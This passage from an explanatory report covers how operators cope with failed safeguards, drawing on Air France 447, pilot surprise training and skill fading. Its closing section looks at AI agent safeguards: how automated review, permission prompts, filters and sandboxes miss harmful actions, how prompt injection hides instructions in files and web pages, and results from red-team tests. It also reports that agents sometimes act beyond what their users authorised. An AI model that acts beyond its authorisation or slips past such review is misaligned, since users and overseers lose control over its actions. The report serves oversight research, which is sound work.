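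Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the colleague said they had lost the speeds and added, "alternate law protections." He had correctly read the two most important facts from the displays. But neither pilot called for the checklist for unreliable speed readings, which includes switching off the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose. The crew left it on, and at times the bars wrongly indicated that they should raise the nose.

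The colleague then noticed the climb and twice told the other pilot to go back down, who lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. The left-hand speed display was working again 31 seconds after the disconnection, but by then the climb had slowed the aircraft by about 50 knots, to 223 knots.

After 46 seconds, the stall warning started again, and the aircraft soon began to shake, as it does close to a stall. Neither pilot mentioned the warning or the shaking. The pilot flying applied full power but kept pulling back, although only lowering the nose could have helped. He later cut the power and tried to extend the speed brakes, perhaps because he thought the aircraft was flying too fast. Meanwhile, the automatic trim system had responded to his steady pull by moving the tail surface to its full nose-up position, where it stayed until the end.

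The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not identify the stall either. The aircraft was soon falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. When the pilot flying finally pushed the stick forward, the angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid again and the stall warning resumed. A pilot who did not know he was in a stall could easily have concluded that pushing forward was the mistake. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

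### Why the crew did not recover

The investigators thought startle and emotional shock could explain the pilot's first excessive movements, but not why he kept pulling back. Landman's model may explain that. The crew had been preparing for turbulence, and the disconnection, the false speeds and a series of messages did not fit that frame. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the investigators suggested the pilots may have thought they faced a much more complex problem than a loss of speed readings. If the pilot then concluded that the aircraft was going too fast, his new frame was wrong, but it would have explained the shaking and the noise and given him a reason to cut the power and keep the nose up. The investigators also thought he might have believed the aircraft was going too fast, and they listed the misleading flight director among the possible reasons.

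Training seems to have contributed too. Pilots had typically learned to respond to signs of a stall by applying full power and holding the nose up, but they had learned this for low altitude, where they have engine power to spare and little height to lose. The pilot may have been following that training at 38,000 feet, where the response did not work because the engines had little extra power.

BEA also criticised the pilots' training, which had not covered flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable speed readings there. The investigators suggested that the pilots may have failed to identify the stall warning because they had met few stalls, stall warnings or episodes of shaking in training. The pilots may also have found it hard to recognise what the change to alternate law meant. Changes to pilot training were among the report's 41 safety recommendations.

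Some commentators have claimed that Airbus crews were taught that the aircraft could not stall, which is close to true in normal law. A pilot who learned this without the condition "in normal law" might well dismiss a stall warning as a fault, especially after two brief warnings. But the crew's behaviour does not prove that they believed this. They may have thought these warnings were false because other instruments had just failed, or the noise and stress may have kept them from taking in the warning at all.

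Whatever the crew believed, a trainer who says "the aircraft cannot stall" or "the pump prevents overdoses" has to add the conditions under which that is true, such as "in normal law" for the aircraft.

### What an operator has to recognise

When a safeguard stops working, the operator has to notice, know which protection is gone, and know what to do first. On Air France 447, one pilot noticed the change to alternate law within seconds. The words "alternate law protections" identify the new state, but not the danger that the pilot can now stall the aircraft or the need to keep the nose low. He may have known this, but neither he nor his colleague acted on it.

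The same knowledge applies to the invented hospital pump described earlier:

| What the operator needs to know | Airbus in alternate law | Hospital pump in basic mode |
|---|---|---|
| How to recognise the change | The autopilot disconnects and the displays show alternate law | The screen shows no drug name |
| Which protection is gone | The computers no longer prevent a stall | The pump no longer blocks overdoses |
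| What protection remains | A stall warning | None against a wrong dose |
| What to do first | Hold a safe nose angle and power setting, and lower the nose if the stall warning sounds | Do not press start until the drug is selected or a second nurse has worked out the dose |

The row on remaining protection helps prevent two mistakes. An operator who thinks everything still works will take risks that are safe only with the missing safeguard, while one who thinks everything has failed may ignore a warning that is still correct, as the Air France crew may have done.

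The first action should be short enough to remember and safe to take before the operator knows the cause, because stress may prevent the operator from working it out for a while. In the US aviation regulator's stall procedure, the pilot disconnects the automation, lowers the nose, and only later adds whatever power is needed. The procedure is short, and a pilot can follow it without knowing why the aircraft stalled. But the pilot still has to recognise the stall, so trainees need to practise linking the cue to the action, not just the action itself.

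Some airlines also teach pilots to manage their own reaction before solving the problem. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots about one such technique, the Reset Method, which they use on real flights. Researchers had previously tested such techniques only in simulators. The pilots' opinions can show whether they find the method usable, but not whether it helps them recover. Using the method could also take up time, and the Air France crew had only 46 seconds between the disconnection and the third stall warning.

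### Poor displays as a cause of surprise

Better training may be the wrong remedy if the equipment hides what operators need to know. Woods and Sarter argue that many surprises result from poor coordination between people and machines, and that it is misleading to blame either "pilot error" or "too much automation." They distinguish between data that is available somewhere in the cockpit and data that a busy pilot can quickly understand. One pilot told them that changes in the small mode labels "can always sneak in unless you stare at it." They think that telling pilots to look at the labels more closely generally doesn't work.

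Air France 447 supports this objection. None of the messages on the crew's screens explicitly identified the problem, and the flight director gave misleading guidance. FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of a US design standard, states that an automated system should keep users informed of its operating mode and tell them when it fails or degrades. An "alternate law" label arguably meets this requirement as written, but a message such as "stall protection lost: keep the nose down" would have been more useful to someone under stress.

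The Dutch survey also supports this, though less strongly than it first appears. De Boer and Dekker used it to compare Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency model with one in which surprises come from the difficulty of making sense of a complex system. They expected pilots who overtrusted automation to lose trust sharply after a surprise, but 106 of 180 pilots (59%) reported no change. Pilots cited a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of cases. The researchers argued that real malfunctions are rare in aviation, so most of these pilots had probably misunderstood a system that was working as designed.

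That interpretation is plausible, but they did not check it against technical records. Trust may also have stayed the same because the pilots had years of experience with the automation, while the students in the spacecraft experiment had less than two hours. And pilots blamed too much trust or complacency for 38 of the 180 surprises, or 21%. The paper's figure of 12% is the share of all 315 causes the pilots named. The real share could be higher, because people may be reluctant to call themselves complacent.

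De Boer and Hurts concluded that surprises reflect the complexity of systems and their interfaces more than pilots' mental errors. Consistent with this, pilots reported more surprises with more complex modes. But pilots who had less flying experience or had been on duty for more than eight hours also reported more. Experience and rest therefore seem to matter as well as design, although a simpler system might also be easier for tired or inexperienced pilots.

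Adding an alarm for every mode change would not solve the problem. Woods and Sarter warn that separate alarms for separate problems give operators more data without helping them find what matters. When the Air France captain returned to the cockpit, he faced a continuous master warning, an intermittent stall warning and confusing instruments, which probably made the stall harder to identify. Woods and Sarter want displays that highlight changes, show what the automation will do next and let pilots spot abnormalities at a glance.

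Operators can respond wrongly even when a display is clear. One of the Air France pilots read out the loss of speed readings and the change of flight control law almost at once, so he noticed the failure but missed a later step. A better message might have helped him take that step, and so might practice in which a change to alternate law led straight to a stall warning. An organisation that cannot change its display soon has to rely on such practice, but it should train operators with the display they will use, including the small label or missing marker they are likely to overlook.

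## Practising for unexpected failures and keeping the skill

Operators who respond perfectly to a failure in a drill may still respond badly when the same failure surprises them at work. In a drill, they usually know what will fail and roughly when, so they practise responding to the failure but not recognising it.

### Announced drills and unexpected failures

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised the results in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). All 18 responded correctly when emergencies arose as they had in training. They frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in situations that training did not normally include. Geven's explanation was that people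 have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that standard drills do not teach this.

The unfamiliar situations may also have been harder, so the result does not show how much surprise alone contributed. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* gives better evidence because each of its 20 pilots recovered from the same simulated stall twice. Both times, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. In one run, the experimenters told the pilots that a stall would come when the aircraft crossed a landmark. In the other, they led the pilots to expect a test of motion illusions and asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began.

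All the pilots had practised eight recoveries shortly before, but they had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall surprised them. Distraction probably explains part of the difference, because the sickness scale was beside the throttles and drew their eyes away from the instruments. This also makes the test more realistic, since operators are often looking at something else when a safeguard fails.

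Errors can be common even just after a briefing. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, briefed 45 Boeing 737 pilots on stall recovery and then had them fly what they thought was a familiarisation approach. A 74-knot tailwind stalled the aircraft at about 2,100 feet. All 45 recovered, but only 10 followed the whole procedure, and only 19 took its most important step, which is to keep pushing the nose down until the stall warning stops. One pilot who followed the procedure lost 610 feet, while a pilot who applied full power and raised the nose then rolled to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet.

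These pilots had not first tried recovering from the same stall with advance notice, so some of their errors may reflect a lack of practice more than surprise. Many also performed poorly in their first announced training run. They improved with instruction, and the average pilot met the desired standard in a later announced test. Announced drills are therefore a reasonable way to teach a response, but a good score in one is weak evidence of how the trainee will respond when surprised.

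### Making practice varied and less predictable

Researchers in the Netherlands tested an alternative with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. If one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side, and below about 80 knots the control surfaces can no longer compensate. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs with either a failed engine or a faulty rudder.

Ten of the pilots practised conventionally. They knew what would fail, and they repeated one kind of run several times before moving on to the next. For the other ten, the experimenters mixed the failures and varied their timing, the wind and the visibility. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would fail. The experimenters explained the failure and the right response afterwards.

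In the main test, at an unfamiliar airport, one engine gradually lost more than half its power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to find a solution they had not practised, such as keeping their speed high until touchdown. The pilots with varied practice understood and handled the problem better. During practice, though, they had taken longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the less effective one.

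Varied practice may work because the details change from run to run while the signs of the failure stay the same, which helps trainees pick out those signs. Mixing the failures also stops trainees from repeating their last response, so they have to choose the right one for each failure. Because the experiment changed predictability, order and circumstances together, it cannot show which mattered most.

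The groups did not differ significantly on another surprise, a false speed reading unrelated to uneven engine power. This suggests that varied practice helped pilots apply a principle they had practised but did not make them better at handling surprises in general. But with ten pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest general benefit.

Techniques like the Reset Method, which pilots use to manage their reaction, might help with unrelated failures. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, reports an experiment in which airline pilots learned to manage the startle effect and then collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. Gathering information is a useful start in most emergencies, but operators still need to know what it means.

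### Practising beyond an alarm

To learn how a failure develops, trainees may have to ignore an alarm that they should normally obey at once. A 2013 European safety bulletin allowed instructors to ask pilots to ignore some signs of an approaching stall during demonstrations. Some training experts feared that this would teach pilots to respond late to real alarms.

In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues compared two ways for 40 airline pilots to practise stall recovery. Half reduced the power themselves and let the aircraft slow down before recovering, continuing past one or more alarms in the more severe exercises. The other half started from a paused simulation of the same situation and had to recover as soon as it began to run. Afterwards, a strong gust caused an unexpected stall while the pilots were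 adjusting the autopilot. The pilots then judged whether each of six situations was a stall.

| Result after training | Let the stall develop (20 pilots) | Recovered at once (20 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before pushing the nose down | 2.36 seconds | 2.49 seconds |
| Average lowest g-force (lower means a firmer push) | 0.50 g | 0.39 g |
| Average time pressure felt, from 0 to 100 | 66 | 53 |
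| Median share of situations judged correctly | 100% | 83% |

The difference in reaction time was not significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that practising past the alarm made pilots respond late. The clearest difference was in time pressure. Compared with a stall test before training, it rose by about 20 points among pilots who had let the stall develop but hardly changed among the others. Differences in how firmly pilots pushed and how well they recognised stalls fell just short of statistical significance.

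The recognition result still deserves attention because four pilots who had always recovered at once mistook the shaking of an aircraft flying too fast for a stall, while none of the others did. Lowering the nose in that situation would make the aircraft go even faster. The gentler push is harder to interpret because it could reflect better control or hesitation. Landman and colleagues tested many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

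Both methods seem worthwhile, since both groups improved on nearly every measure, according to *Negative transfer of training*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report on the experiment. It also warns that stalls pilots bring on at their own pace differ from the sudden events they meet in service. Trainers can address this by announcing a failure and letting it develop once or twice as a demonstration, then presenting it suddenly and requiring a response to the first alarm. Landman and colleagues similarly recommend combining stalls that pilots cause themselves with surprise scenarios in which they have to take over.

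Trainers can also turn the alarm off during the demonstration. Schroeder and colleagues turned it off while pilots deliberately entered a stall, so that the pilots would not practise ignoring the warning, and turned it back on when it was time to recover. This method suits training for misses, in which the alarm fails to sound, particularly well.

### How regulators changed stall training

The old full-power stall drill, which the Air France pilot may have been following, also required pilots to lose as little height as possible. At a safety seminar covered in Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010), Boeing captain Dave Carbaugh said that pilots often flew the drill as a scripted precision exercise to prepare for a test. The emphasis on height discouraged them from lowering the nose and so could prolong the stall.

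The drills also differed from real events in ways the pilots' scores would not show. Pilots typically practised between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, but the recent accidents had begun at high altitude or on the approach to landing. David McKenney, a United Airlines captain who had co-chaired an FAA-industry working group, said almost all the events had occurred on a final approach with the autopilot on. Few if any pilots had practised a stall in that condition. Trainers in other fields can make the same comparison by listing the circumstances of past failures and checking which appear in their drills.

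Five aircraft manufacturers, including Airbus and Boeing, agreed on a common procedure that puts lowering the nose before adding power. McKenney also suggested that instructors surprise crews with signs of a stall during simulator sessions on other subjects, and recommended repeating stall training at least every three years. At the time, pilots in some parts of the world practised approaching a stall only when they qualified on a new type of aircraft.

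After the Air France 447 accident, the BEA made recommendations on pilot training, simulators and the exercises flown in them. In 2015 the FAA and EASA advised airlines to include surprise and startle when training pilots to prevent and recover from loss of control. Training for surprise was then due to become compulsory.

The United States also required airlines to train pilots in full stalls, beyond the first warning, by 12 March 2019. Before the reform, most simulators did not represent a full stall accurately enough to teach recovery from one. According to Flight Safety Foundation, simulators used for this training must meet new standards, and airlines may use unmodified ones only to practise approaching a stall.

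Simulated failures should be realistic because trainees may otherwise learn the wrong signs. Nine test pilots tried several simulated stalls for Schroeder and colleagues. Most found the shaking too weak, even after the researchers had more than doubled it, and the pilots disagreed about how far the aircraft should roll. Airbus ran a rare test of whether simulator training carries over to a real aircraft. Four instructor pilots who had never experienced a stall in airline service practised the new recovery in a simulator and then flew stalls in a real A320. One entered a second stall while recovering, and some did not recognise the shaking in a high-altitude exercise. Four pilots are too few to measure how well the training works, but their difficulties show that pilots can learn the recovery movements and still fail to recognise the signs of a stall.

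### Which skills fade between failures

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported on pilots who learned to fly by instruments and then did not fly for four months. The pilots largely kept their "hand-eye" skills of reading the instruments and moving the controls. They lost much more of their thinking skills, such as remembering the steps of a procedure or working out where the aircraft was.

Airline pilots who use automation still fly regularly, which may limit how much skill they lose. NASA researchers tested 16 active 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. When the pilots flew by hand, most kept to their assigned course and height, though some had trouble with speed. But when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all of them could tune the radio equipment, so most of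 the trouble lay in keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next.

The researchers also secretly turned off the automated safeguard that normally announces instrument failures, and then introduced such failures. When their altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were correct. All five who did not compare them strayed from their assigned height, as did seven of the 11 who did. When every speed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning sounded. Eight pilots set off the warning between four and 13 times.

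Noticing a problem was much easier than working out what it meant and acting on it. Pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instruments at their airlines did no better, possibly because airlines repeat a few familiar failures. That explanation would fit the results on varied practice.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also set off more stall warnings (correlation 0.76). The researchers suggested that pilots keep their thinking skills by following what the automation is doing, and lose them by letting their minds wander. The correlation does not prove this, because a pilot with weaker skills might also find it harder to follow the automation. The researchers also had no earlier test results for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

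The pilots' habits may help explain the division. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep in practice, but only two also turned off the flight director, and none practised navigating without the computer's route. They practised flying by hand but still relied on the automation for much of the mental work.

Doctors may lose skill in a similar way. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, cite evidence that doctors who went back to working without AI found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than before.

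The evidence comes from a 2025 observational study, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. For example, the patients may have changed. If half of a hospital's patients have an adenoma and doctors find it in 60% of those patients, the detection rate is 30%. If only 40% of the next year's patients have one, the rate drops to 24% with no change in the doctors' skill. Doctors may also have used AI for only some kinds of patients, or had less time for each examination.

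Even if AI use caused the fall in detection, the doctors may still have been able to recognise adenomas. They may have grown used to waiting for the software's marks and needed only a few examinations to search actively again. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to keep doing part of their work without AI, then compare how well all the doctors detect adenomas without it. It would also follow them long enough to see whether detection recovers.

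### Choosing the failures and how to present them

Practice time is limited, so planners should start with failures that could cause serious harm and leave the operator little time. An operator with 30 seconds has to recognise the failure and remember the first action, without the checklist or expert that someone with an hour could consult. Because varied practice in the Dutch experiment helped with a related failure but not an unrelated one, the chosen failures should also cover each principle operators need to understand. For the invented hospital pump, they could include a mistyped weight and a pump left in basic mode.

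For each failure, the trainer can then separate the signs that always accompany it from the details that vary. In basic mode, the screen never shows a drug name, but the drug, the patient, the time of the shift and the reason the pump is in that mode can all vary. If every drill begins with a colleague restarting the pump, nurses may learn to look for the missing name only after a restart.

Trainees also need to practise with normal situations that look like failures. In the stall-recognition test, the pilots did worst when the aircraft was banked at 45 degrees but had not stalled, and only 78% judged that case correctly. A nurse who has only practised with faulty pumps could likewise become suspicious of every unusual dose, so some exercises should include an unusual dose that is correct.

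Trainers should announce less about a failure as the trainee progresses. Beginners should know which failure is coming, because they are still learning the response. Once they can respond reliably, the trainer can mix different failures and say only that something will fail. Later, a failure should come without notice in a session about something else, as McKenney suggested for stalls. After one surprise, trainees will probably watch for another, so a trainer cannot count on more than one real surprise per session. Some sessions should contain no surprise, or trainees will learn to expect one.

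### How often to repeat the practice

The right interval depends on how quickly operators forget, which can be described with a simple model. Let *a* be the chance that operators handle a failure correctly just after practice and *b* the chance once they have forgotten all they are going to forget. If half of the difference disappears every *h* months, the chance after *t* months is

*b* + (*a* − *b*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

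A real failure can happen at any time between practice sessions, so a planner needs the average success rate over the whole interval. The table shows this average for operators who handle 90% of failures just after practice and would eventually fall to 30% without more practice. The two half-lives are invented to compare fast and slow forgetting.

| Time between sessions | Average success if *h* is 6 months | Average success if *h* is 2 years |
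|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 81% | 87% |
| 6 months | 73% | 85% |
| 1 year | 62% | 81% |
| 3 years | 44% | 67% |

Moving from yearly to six-monthly practice adds about 11 percentage points if operators forget quickly but only about 4 if they forget slowly. An organisation therefore can't tell whether the extra session is worth its cost unless it knows how fast its operators forget.

Published research gives little help with choosing an interval between training sessions. The surprise tests in the Dutch experiments took place in the same session as the practice. Mengelkoch and his colleagues measured forgetting after a single interval of four months. Boet and colleagues (2011) found that people retained a complex medical procedure for at least a year after one realistic simulator session, which suggests that forgetting can be slow for some tasks. Specialists recommended the three-year limit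 for stall training, but the seminar report includes no experiment comparing it with shorter intervals. None of these results shows how long an operator stays able to recognise an unexpected safeguard failure.

It is sensible to practise thinking skills more often than well-learned movements, and to treat the time between practice sessions as provisional. The organisation can give operators an unannounced failure at the start of a refresher session, before any instruction, and record how long ago each person last practised. If those who practised a year ago do much worse than those who practised six months ago, it should shorten the interval. Small organisations may need to pool their results, because with 50 people in each group and success rates of 60% and 45%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, larger than the 15-point difference between the groups.

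Diagnosing a false reading or recalculating a dose takes little equipment, so operators could practise these for a few minutes every month without a full simulator. The organisation can keep the expensive simulator for failures in which timing, movement or teamwork matters.

### How much work to do without the safeguard

Operators can also keep a skill by using it in ordinary work. The safeguard can stay on if they make their own decision before seeing the automated answer. A nurse could work out a dose and write it down before entering it in the pump, which would still block an overdose. In an editorial, Vaishya and Vaish propose the same order for trainee surgeons, who would form their own diagnosis and treatment plan before comparing them with the AI's. They also propose periodic "AI-off" assessments, but report no trial of either idea.

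Unaided work has to exercise the skill that the safeguard has taken over. A nurse who copies a dose from the prescription into the pump by hand gets no practice at calculating it. Trainees who have never mastered the skill need instruction first, because occasional unaided work can only preserve what they have already learned.

No experiment described here shows how much unaided work is enough to keep the skill. If a nurse works 220 shifts a year and calculates one dose per shift independently, at two minutes each, the practice takes a little over seven hours a year. A hospital could start with one dose per shift, choosing doses for which a mistake would be most serious, and increase the number if nurses' unaided calculations become slower or less accurate.

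## How people rely on the safeguards built into AI systems

The safeguards in an AI system are less fixed than the dose limit on a hospital pump, which stays the same however the nurse words the order. An operator of an AI system also usually depends on several such safeguards at once. This matters most for people who supervise AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents are already widely used and researchers can test whether the result is correct.

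### Six kinds of safeguard and how they fail

| Safeguard | What it does | What a miss looks like | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model has learned to decline harmful requests | A dangerous answer in the model's usual helpful tone | The person who asked, who may not see the danger or may have wanted the answer |
| Input or output filter | Separate software blocks harmful text going into or out of the model | Harmful text that arrives like any other | Often nobody |
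| Permission request | The agent asks a person before it acts | The person approves a harmful action, or the agent acts without asking | Whoever finds the damage |
| Automated review | Another AI model allows or blocks each action | A harmful action goes ahead with no message | Whoever finds the damage |
| Isolated test environment | Barriers keep a test away from real systems | The agent reaches a real system during what looks like a normal test | Perhaps the owner of that system |
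| Monitoring | Software or staff search records for signs of trouble | The trouble is in the records, but no alert appears | Whoever next reads them for another reason |

Operators see these safeguards succeed far more often than miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions include a blocked action at Gusto, a company that uses automated review in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Staff see each block but may never learn what the review wrongly let through, so they can come to check less, as with other safeguards.

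Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the mode's automated review missed some kinds of unsafe action more often than others. The review let through 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true rate for the second group could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The review also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says it should not replace careful human checking of high-stakes infrastructure.

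Permission requests differ from the other five because the operator is part of the safeguard. The agent's designers count on the operator to stop a bad action, but the operator may assume the agent would not have proposed one.

### Why past performance is a poor guide

An interlock's behaviour depends on a few physical or numerical conditions, while an AI model's can also depend on how somebody words a request. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 invented radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a dangerous finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. When told to report everything significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the four models mentioned it in 8%, 9%, 48% and 53% of cases. When told to report only the nodule, they never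 mentioned it.

In the last result, the model was arguably just following instructions, but a doctor could easily ask for a nodule work-up and be reassured when the answer mentions nothing else. A colleague who asks more open questions would find the same model almost perfect. Shin worked alone, used some older models and relied mainly on other AI models to judge the answers, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems. In a follow-up with 24 cases, a separate model with an open-ended instruction caught every omission. That is promising, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%.

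Updates can also change which cases a safeguard misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's automated review with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the review. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but an operator who had learned what the old version would block would now be wrong about some actions.

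Adding safeguards helps less if they fail on the same cases, as the display and alarms did at Buncefield. Two safeguards that each miss one harmful action in ten will together miss one in 100 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always miss the same actions. AI safeguards may miss many of the same actions because developers often build them from similar models trained on similar data. In an interview for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer described giving the same prompt to two agents and feeling more confident when their reports agreed. Agreement supports a result only to the extent that the two agents would have made different mistakes.

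Attackers also cause some failures deliberately. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, worries more about prompt injection than about agents' accidents. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an agent to read and follow. Attackers look for the conditions in which a safeguard fails and can reuse any method that works, so a safeguard that missed one attack in 1,000 last month may miss most of them next month.

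Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code against 72 prompt injections, running each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded while automated review was on. Because ten runs of the same attack are not independent, this result only rules out a success rate above about 4%. If all 720 attempts had been independent, the limit would be about 0.4%. Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like these, which the testers had developed against an older model. The test also shows little about how much the review helped, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it.

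### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic has reported that users approve most of Claude Code's permission requests, giving figures of 93% in its engineering article and 97% in August 2026. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests.

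Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. A plan gives users a chance to change the agent's approach, and it may be easier to judge than a single command in the middle of a long task. Users may also reject plans as a matter of taste, so the difference in rejection rates does not measure how much more carefully they check plans.

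Planted failures give better evidence. Through a research company, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a special test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Automated review blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic's figures for the overlap make it possible to work out the full results:

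| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated review allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the automated review would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the review alone. Testers caught just those six of the 116 commands that the review missed, but would have caught about 17 if they had done as well on these as on the other commands. The difference suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise. A manager who adds a human approver to automated review should therefore not assume that the approver will catch the commands it misses as often as other commands.

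Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that repeated harmless requests make people check less. The drop may also reflect which testers got that far, since those who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

The low overall rate probably doesn't apply to someone protecting their own company's database. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But testers who knew they were being evaluated had a reason to be more careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make automated review the default for many subscribers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

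The company's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval but stresses that it still let through 11% of the planted commands.

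### Whether experienced users supervise less or differently

Many users reduce the number of permission requests they see. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned requests off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change files or run programs. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests bypassed.

Users let AI agents run with full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Anthropic's February 2026 study that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users, so the increase in automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean growing overreliance. Anthropic's explanation is that new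 users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Some of the change may reflect users' preferences rather than trust. Claude Code originally asked for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that users may have changed the settings to suit themselves. The figures may also come from different people, because those who found the agent unreliable could have stopped using it long before session 750.

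The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues partly support the idea that experienced users supervise differently. They spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by setting limits on what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and splitting large jobs into small tasks that they could test separately. They reviewed the results afterwards but rarely watched the agent work, which fits poorly with Anthropic's description of users who monitor and intervene. The researchers think the small tasks made watching seem unnecessary, so the finding may not apply to agents that run for hours.

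The developers also used shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work:

- They treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They accepted code because it passed its tests.
- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent more when they knew little about the subject themselves.

Developers' practices varied. One read and approved every line, while another had added a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary because there was more output than anyone could fully check. The shortcuts are often reasonable, but each depends on something else being right. For example, a developer who reads only the test results is using the tests as a safeguard and needs to know what they miss.

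The usage figures and interviews don't show whether experienced users catch more faults. An experiment that measured this found no sign that experience with agents helped.

### Checks that do not reveal the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a fault that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent fault, which the check did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not prove the code met every requirement.

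Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results (39%). When they missed one, they were usually confident: in 34 of 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had seldom simply accepted the agent's work. The researchers traced how far each person's checking got:

| Stage | Tasks with a silent fault (of 71) |
|---|---|
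| Did any checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. The biggest drop came between doing some checking and checking something relevant. In one task, the agent wrote code that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, would not necessarily expose the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. A supervisor who only counted checks would have seen extra checking in 92% of these tasks and concluded that oversight was working well.

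People who often used agents were no better at finding silent faults than people who used them less. Programming skill seemed to help, as the six beginners fixed 17% of the faults and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups were small. These results weaken the case that experienced users of agents supervise them better, since they may know the agent well without knowing what correct work looks like.

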